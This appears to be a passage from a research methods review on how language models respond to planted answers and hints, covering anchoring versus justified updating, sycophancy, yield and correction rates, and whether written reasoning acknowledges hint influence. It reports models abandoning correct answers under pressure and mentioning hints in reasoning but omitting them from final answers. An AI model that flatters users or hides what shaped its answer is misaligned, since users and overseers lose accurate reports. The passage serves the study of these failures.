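To find out whether a model can tell right seeds from wrong ones, the researcher should compare seeds that the model was equally likely to choose as answers beforehand. Boundary items allow this comparison within a single question. Suppose a model without a seed chooses the right option 40% of the time and one particular wrong option also 40% of the time. The researcher plants each in turn. If planting an option only adds 2 to its log-odds, each option rises to 83% when planted. If the right one rises to 90% and the wrong one to 60%, the model has used something besides the seed's presence and its own starting preference.

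The 40% should come from the same review request without the seed. Asking for a review can improve answers by itself, as the four-condition comparison of drafts showed for code. Without that baseline, the improvement would look like good judgment about seeds.

The dog experiment gives some indirect evidence about the result for small models. Options that a model already favors are correct more often than options it considers unlikely. If the models had recognized correct hints, the push should have grown with the starting probability, but it stayed about level. This isn't conclusive, because the study didn't compare correct and incorrect hints at the same starting probability.

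### Tests that separate the explanations

Several changes to the seed or its source affect the results differently depending on what the model is doing, such as anchoring or reasoning. The table shows the results to expect from a model that does only one of these things.

| Test | Copying | Justified use of information | Re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong seeds, equally likely beforehand | Both gain equally | Bare answers gain equally; right answers gain more if they come with reasons to check | Neither gains |
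| Bare answer or argument | Same effect | A sound argument adds weight; a flawed one adds little if the model can find the flaw | Neither has an effect |
| Stated accuracy of the source | Same effect at any accuracy | Effect grows with accuracy, is zero at chance and reverses below chance | No effect at any accuracy |
| Irrelevant or informative seed | Same effect | Only the informative seed has an effect | Neither has an effect |
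| Recomputing before a change | Answer changes without new work | Model checks the seed, or accepts it from a source better than itself | New work ends where unseeded runs end |

"Justified" here refers to what the model could know when it answered. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make this point about updates in general, noting that good evidence can support a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true. If the prompt describes a source as 95% accurate and the source is wrong this time, a model that follows it is marked wrong but hasn't made an error of judgment.

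Comparing how far a model moves towards right and wrong seeds can fail to separate anchoring from reasoning. If the seed is a bare letter and the model can't work out the answer, it has no way to check the seed. A perfect Bayesian would then move equally towards right and wrong seeds, and so would a model that just copies the seed. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to vary what the prompt reveals about the seed's source.

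Stating the source's accuracy gives the most exact prediction. On a four-option question, a source with accuracy $r$ names option X with probability $r$ if X is right. If X is wrong, a source that spreads its mistakes evenly names it with probability $(1-r)/3$. The correct push is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}} = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The justified push towards the hint is zero when its stated accuracy is 25%, which is chance on four options, and negative below that. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the push should grow by 5.89. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found that it grew by 1.46 in the Qwen model and 0.40 in the Gemma model. Both models still moved towards the hint when the prompt stated that its source was never right. Their response to stated accuracy was therefore much closer to copying than to justified use. They could use negative information in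 a plainer form, however, and moved away from X when told that a professor thought the answer was not X.

Those are very small models, and larger ones do better. Shapira and colleagues planted wrong answers in prompts to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). All four adopted the answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. A model that only copied the answer, or only re-solved the problem, would adopt it at the same rate whatever the stated accuracy, so neither description fits these models. But the study didn't compare the size of the increase with Bayes' rule. A model can respond to stated accuracy and still give every source too much weight, as Gemma 3 12B did with its invented adviser.

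The same experiments tested whether the models were just trying to please the user. In one version, the model was told that the user would see its answer, and in another, that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong belief moved answers by a similar amount in both, so trying to please the user doesn't seem to explain much of the shift.

The effect of arguments also rules out pure anchoring and pure reasoning as explanations for at least one model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that when the model could see its own worked answer, a note with an argument changed many more answers than a note without one, whether the argument was true or false. A model that only copied the note's answer would have ignored the arguments. True arguments had the larger effect, which could mean that the model evaluated them, but the true and false arguments were tested on different questions,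 some of which the model had first answered correctly and others incorrectly. A fair test would give both arguments on the same question and match the starting probabilities of the two options.

Source selectivity, the difference between the two anchoring indices that Jhang calculated, is a suitable measure for irrelevant and informative seeds. A value near zero is ambiguous because it can come from a model that copies, and so moves towards both numbers, or from one that knows the answer and moves towards neither. The researcher therefore has to look at the two indices separately.

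To see whether a model recomputes, Huang and Zhang counted arithmetic replies with at least three written intermediate values. They used this count to distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-corrections from Claude Haiku 4.5's unexplained changes. The method works best when an answer takes several steps. A reply without visible work may still reflect hidden reasoning, and a model whose calculation ends at the planted answer may have worked backward from it. Researchers can check for this second problem by planting a different answer. If the new calculation ends at the new planted answer, the calculation didn't determine the model's answer.

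A real model will probably not fit any of the columns exactly. It may copy the planted answer when it can't solve a question and re-solve the question when it can. The average over all questions will then look like moderate, sensible updating. Reporting results separately for stable questions and boundary items makes this mixture easier to spot.

### Why yield and correction rates belong together

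A model can score perfectly on either rate without evaluating anything. A model that never changes an answer has a yield rate of zero, but it also corrects none of its mistakes. One that accepts every suggestion corrects all of its mistakes when the suggestions are right, but loses all of its right answers when they are wrong.

If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, the accuracy after revision is

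$$A_{\text{final}} = a(1-y) + (1-a)c$$

where $y$ is the yield rate and $c$ is the correction rate. Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time, corrects 40% of its wrong answers and gives up 20% of its right ones. The correction rate is twice the yield rate, yet accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, because the model had more right answers to lose.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave up right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the next message contained a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Averaged over four datasets, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. The experiment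 had no second turn with neutral content, so we can't tell how many of the corrections would have happened without the note.

They then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. For Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, this lowered the yield rate by 33 points. It also lowered the correction rate by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 49 when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. The training would have looked successful to a developer who measured only the yield rate.

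Training can lower the yield rate without lowering the correction rate. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training lowered the same model's yield rate by 42 points and raised its correction rate by about 10 points. Training for both goals together also helped, but the two rates didn't both improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link when they compared models. When half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from apparently reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users. This also made the models less likely to accept corrections from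 credible sources, although their scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

The yield rate and the correction rate aren't directly comparable, even when they are reported together. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer 2,500 questions and then read the answers of six simulated peers. Compared with a divided group, six peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised the yield rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six who gave the right answer raised the correction rate only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

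The researchers themselves give two other possible reasons for the gap. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons for their answers, so a model that had missed the right answer had little help in understanding it.

The baseline also contributes. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Switching to six right peers adds three votes for the right answer, while switching to six wrong peers removes three votes for the right answer and adds five for one wrong answer, a much bigger change. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed a unanimous group almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its right answers to a wrong group and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers after a right group. Yet its yield rate rose by 91 points from the baseline and its correction rate by only 43, because the divided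 group had already led it to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Asking the models to reflect after reading the peers' answers lowered the yield rate from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also lowered the correction rate from 52.7% to 33.4%. Qu and colleagues found that the models often simply went back to their first answer. An experiment with only wrong peers would have shown only the drop in the yield rate, and reflection would have seemed to improve the models' judgment.

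Yield and correction rates also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. When the group was unanimous and wrong, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the group's answer, compared with 20.7% when the group was divided. Excess adoption includes these changes, so it is worth reporting with the two rates.

### What a written explanation can show

A model can use a seed without mentioning it, so its written reasoning may not show why it changed its answer. Some explanations do mention the influence, as when Qwen 3.5 2B wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition" in the dog experiment.

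Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with written hints at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 trials. In 69.7% of these trials, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the model's reasoning as acknowledging that it relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The hint most like a planted first answer told the model that it had chosen a particular answer, which was wrong, in an earlier conversation. The model's reasoning showed signs of this hint in 35.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any hint. A researcher who searched the reasoning for such signs would have missed the hint in nearly two thirds of cases.

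Some of the reasoning that left out the hint may have been accurate, because the hint may not have influenced the answer. Young ran each question once without a hint and counted a trial as influenced if the answer changed to the hinted one when the hint was added. Only 650 of 5,976 trials with the earlier-answer hint met this condition. If 3% of all the trials would have moved to that answer on a rerun without the hint, then the hint did not cause about 180 of the 650 changes. Excluding those trials could raise the acknowledgment rate to as much as 49%. Running each question several times without the hint would have shown how large this correction should be.

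The rate also depends on how the hint is written. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had found 39% in the 2025 study from which Young took the types of hint. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging criteria and possibly the model version differed too.

Users who see only the final answer have even less evidence of the hint's influence than those who can read the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports similar totals, which imply that in more than half of the influenced cases, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer.

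Mentioning a suggestion doesn't prove that it influenced the model, which can mention it and still reach the same answer independently. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young's automated check, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted 97.3% of the reasoning texts as acknowledging it. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, found that it did in only 53.9%. A more direct test is to remove the hint and run the question again to see whether the answer changes.
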